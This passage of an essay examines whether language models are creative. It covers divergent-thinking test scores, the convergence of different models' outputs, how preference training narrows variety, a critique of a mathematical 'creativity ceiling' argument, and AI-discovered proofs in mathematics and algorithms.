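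The dilemma may be largely due to how the researchers set up the AI. Everyone in Doshi and Hauser's experiment drew ideas from one model given one fixed request. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the experiment by having a model write 300 plots as ten different characters. The plots were varied, which suggests that the loss of variety comes from everyone using AI in the same way and that designers could avoid it. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier studies for covering only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users.

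### Ten unrelated words

The word test that Doshi and Hauser used is the Divergent Association Task. Psychologists developed it to measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied ideas. A computer scores it with word embeddings, using a formula that *Probing the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) sets out:

score = 100 × the average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of words.

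If the words in a list have an average similarity of 0.22, the list scores 78, close to the 77 that Doshi and Hauser's writers averaged. Including both "cat" and "dog" lowers the score because the two words appear in similar contexts. The test takes a few minutes and needs no human judges, so researchers can give it to thousands of people and programs.

Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared the scores of 100,000 people with those of many models released between January 2023 and June 2025. GPT-4 and several others beat the average person, but none matched the average of the higher-scoring half of people. Raising GPT-4's temperature brought its average to 85.6, higher than 72 percent of the human scores. Newer versions of GPT-4 did not consistently score higher than the original, and GPT-4-turbo scored clearly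 lower. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* tested 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters and found that increases in size brought smaller and smaller gains. Making models bigger may therefore not be enough to match the most creative people on this test.

The word lists reveal repetition that the scores miss. GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90 percent of its lists, and GPT-4 put "microscope" in 70 percent. The word people used most often, "car", appeared in 1.4 percent of their lists. The formula scores each list separately, so a program that gave the same excellent list every time would beat most people. This is a purer form of Doshi and Hauser's dilemma, since a model can look creative in every answer while repeating the same idea.

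Other tests of divergent thinking have produced conflicting results. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, found GPT-4 more original than 151 people on three tests, including one that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. But PsyPost's *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn't outshined humans in creative idea generation* describes a pooled analysis in which such advantages did not hold up. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) attributes the contradictions to differences in method, and criticizes treating people as one group when some are far more creative than others.

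The word test also may not measure creativity in a machine at all. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out that the test mainly captures novelty, and compares the models with a program that picks words at random from a dictionary database. Random words tend to be unrelated, and picking them takes no imagination. People who score high on the test also tend to do well on other creative tasks, but the same may not be true of a program.

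Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues therefore also compared haikus and film synopses. People scored higher than GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on a measure of how widely the meanings in a text range. These people were probably skilled writers, unlike most of those who took the word test. The human haikus kept less strictly to the traditional subject of nature, which probably raised their scores, though a strict judge might count it as a fault.

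### Time is a river

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues mainly examined whether different companies' models also resemble one another. They gave more than 70 models 100 real requests that had no single right answer, had each model answer every request 50 times, and reported 25 of the models in detail. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, at 0.71 to 0.82.

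Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases, including "with bold, eye-catching", to describe a line of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a page about success, though this is less surprising because they have the same developer. If rival companies' models converge like this, a writer who consults three chatbots may get similar ideas from all of them.

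Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, agreed that the answers were concentrated but disputed how much the figures proved. Jiang and colleagues had shown the time metaphors as two clusters, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues sorted 2,150 of the original team's answers by what each compared time to, 90.2 percent mentioned a river and only 3.3 percent weaving, and the rest included many rarer images. By this count, the answers look even more alike than Jiang and colleagues had described. But time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so it made the theory look stronger than most of the other topics would have.

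Their criticism of the similarity figures is more serious. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so comparing them with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11, makes 0.8 look more extreme than it is. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Ordinary pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, though much less than the comparison with unrelated requests implied.

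Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison. Heraclitus's river is famous, so people might choose that metaphor nearly as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online but abandoned them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared human stories from a Reddit forum for amateur writers with stories that ten models wrote from the same prompts. The models' stories were more alike than the human ones, according to both human raters and three automatic methods. The most advanced models, in particular, converged on a generic story that resembled any one human story fairly well, but their stories as a group were less varied than the human ones.

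The human stories came from many people, while each set of machine stories came from a single model. A novelist who had to write fifty stories from one prompt would also start repeating favorite names and endings, so the comparison is an unfair test of whether a model is less original than one writer. It is the right comparison, though, for predicting what readers will find if a few models write for millions of people.

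### How ratings narrow the range

Copying the most common material in the training text cannot fully explain the repetition. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that 88.3 percent of 20,000 stories by four models from different developers contained at least one of 11 words, mostly characters' names, places and professions. One of the developers, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data, so the researchers could check the stories it had used to turn its text predictor into an assistant. Only about 4 percent of those stories (3,053 of 78,958) contained any of the words.

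Something in training seems to turn a mild tendency into a habit, and learning from human ratings can do this. Developers train the language model to earn high scores from a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. To stop the language model from drifting too far, they add a penalty for departing from its original probabilities. In the usual version, the best compromise gives each answer a weight:

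new weight = old probability × e^(score ÷ strength of the penalty).

Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities. Suppose a model compares time to a river 40 percent of the time, and to a thief or a glacier 30 percent each. The reward model scores the river one point higher than the other two, which tie. With a penalty strength of 0.5, the river's weight grows by a factor of about 7.4, and its share rises from 40 to 83 percent. At a strength of 0.25, the share is 97 percent. A small, consistent preference for rivers is enough to cause this, even if nobody dislikes the other comparisons.

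A reward model may even create a preference that people don't share. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments, 25 for each item, and found that people often disagreed about which of the answers with similar average ratings was better. Reward models matched human ratings much less closely on answers that people liked about equally. When a reward model scores one of these answers higher, training then drives out the other.

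Ratings are probably only one cause of the sameness. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may share data sources or train on text that other models wrote, which would help explain why rival companies' models sound alike.

Users may be able to recover some variety by changing how the program picks words, but the evidence is mixed. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which discards any token much less likely than the top candidate (in their case, less than a tenth as likely), so that the temperature can be set high without producing much nonsense. Even so, 61.2 percent of pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that min-p had never been shown to increase variety, so its failure proves little about other methods. D K and Hatzel found that neither raising the temperature nor telling the models what to avoid helped much with stories. Temperature affects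 one token at a time, so a model can vary every sentence and still repeat the same plot.

Changing the prompt does more, at least for metaphors. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The number of distinct ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could be due to chance, and more answers became impossible to classify.

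The ten personas had a similar purpose. Fine-tuning on one novelist's books is a more drastic remedy, and it removed many stock phrases. In each case, a person has to decide how the model's writing should differ from its usual output. But a company could also vary the instructions automatically, so that users wouldn't have to think of anything.

### Cropley's ceiling

In November 2025, David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, published a mathematical argument that remedies of this kind can have only a limited effect. His university, the University of South Australia (2025), announced that language models will "never rival the originality or ingenuity of the most creative individuals".

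The argument starts from the standard definition of creativity. Cropley multiplies effectiveness by novelty, so that anything that lacks either one scores zero. The next step is to apply this to the way a language model chooses words. If the model gives a word the probability p, Cropley takes p as the word's effectiveness, since likely words fit their context. Its novelty is then 1 − p, since likely words are unsurprising. This gives

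creativity = p × (1 − p) = 0.25 − (p − 0.5)².

A square is never negative, so the score cannot exceed 0.25, which it reaches when p is one half. Mansfield (2025), in *Redefining AI Creativity Limits*, says this limit puts the models at the level of an average person. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, describes it as the level of an amateur.

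The algebra is correct, but the argument depends on treating a word's probability as a measure of how good it is. Suppose the model that completes "grief hit her like a" with "wave" 60 percent of the time gives "parking", as in "parking ticket", a probability of 1 percent. The cliché scores 0.24, almost the maximum, while "parking" scores 0.01, the same as a misprint with that probability. A reader might well find the parking ticket both more surprising and more apt than the wave, but the formula can't rate one word higher than another on both, because it defines novelty as one minus effectiveness.

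The score also depends on the size of the unit. A word with a probability of 90 percent is, by this measure, effective and not at all new. A passage of 100 such words has a probability of 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.003 percent, so it would count as almost perfectly novel and almost useless, though every word in it is effective and predictable. Readers judge a story by its premise, characters and ending, which no single word contains. Kafka, for example, wrote about a salesman who turns into an insect, but described the consequences in rather plain sentences.

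The ceiling also applies to people. A language model can assign a probability to every word Shakespeare wrote, so by this formula none of his words could score above 0.25. Cropley could reply that readers, not probabilities, should decide how effective Shakespeare's writing is. But then readers should also judge the machine's writing, and trained writers have preferred some machine passages to their colleagues' work.

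The rest of the argument is a fair description of a model that only draws words at random. Its likely words are often dull and its unlikely words are often wrong, so no temperature setting can fix both problems. Developers can get around this by training the model to make better words more likely, or by generating many attempts and keeping the good ones. The second method works best where a computer can recognize a good attempt.

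### New proofs

In mathematics, the claim that language models can produce nothing new was disproved in 2026. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026), published in May, discusses the refutation of a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface could be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number cannot exceed n raised to a power that approaches 1 as n grows. An internal OpenAI model used algebraic number theory to construct sets of points for which the power stays above 1 by about 10⁻³⁸, and any fixed excess is enough to refute the conjecture. The mathematician Will Sawin soon extended the model's idea and raised the power to 1.014.

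*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented a result in October that upset more of its field. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The APSP problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³. Decades of work had produced only slight speedups, and computer scientists had built a theory on the assumption that nobody could lower these exponents. Claude, Anthropic's model, discovered an algorithm that lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and explained it, and Claude checked the main results with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof.

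The algorithm uses older work in a new way. Researchers already knew that both problems could be converted into a question about triangles in a network, and they had taken this as a sign that the triangle question was hard. Answering it requires selected entries from the product of two large tables of numbers. The known methods either calculated each entry separately or calculated the whole product quickly and ignored most of it. The new algorithm starts from Don Coppersmith's 1982 algorithm for the whole product and skips the operations that the selected entries do not need. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algorithms and failed.

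Later that month, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) overturned another standard assumption, about how long it must take to solve a type of logic puzzle. An internal Claude model discovered this algorithm too, and the algorithm also has a proof in Lean.

These results are new and correct, so they meet the standard definition of creativity. They are also hard to explain as an average of the training text. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a two-year-old draft that calls the assumptions about 3SUM and APSP "widely believed". A program that could only repeat the consensus would have reported that no such algorithm existed.

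The October result only combined pieces that people had made, since it depends on Coppersmith's algorithm and on conversions that researchers had worked out over many years. But most human mathematics also combines earlier work, and Boden counted apt combination as one of the three kinds of creativity. A stronger reason for skepticism is that none of these proofs introduced a new set of rules for mathematics, as Schoenberg did for music.

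Success with proofs does not transfer easily to fiction, because checking a proof does not require taste. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a model that makes 5,000 attempts has a better than 99 percent chance of at least one success, and a checker like Lean can reject the failures. A publisher would need someone to read 5,000 novels, and AI judges are a poor substitute because they tend to favor predictable prose. In training, developers can reward a correct proof however strange it looks, but a strange story is rewarded only if raters like it, and they may prefer a familiar one.

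Repetition also does less harm in mathematics than in fiction. One proof settles a question, so it doesn't matter if every model finds the same one, but the hundredth story about Elias and his lighthouse is worth much less than the first.

Frey and Osborne's claim that algorithms do best where people can specify the target therefore holds up better than the claim that they produce nothing new. Even in mathematics, the computer checks only whether a proof is correct, and people decide whether it matters. The new method for finding three numbers that add up to zero would save less than 2 percent of the steps on a list of a billion numbers, but computer scientists cared because they had spent decades explaining why any such saving would be remarkable. Novelists have no list of open problems, so a writer who does something new must also persuade readers that it was worth doing.
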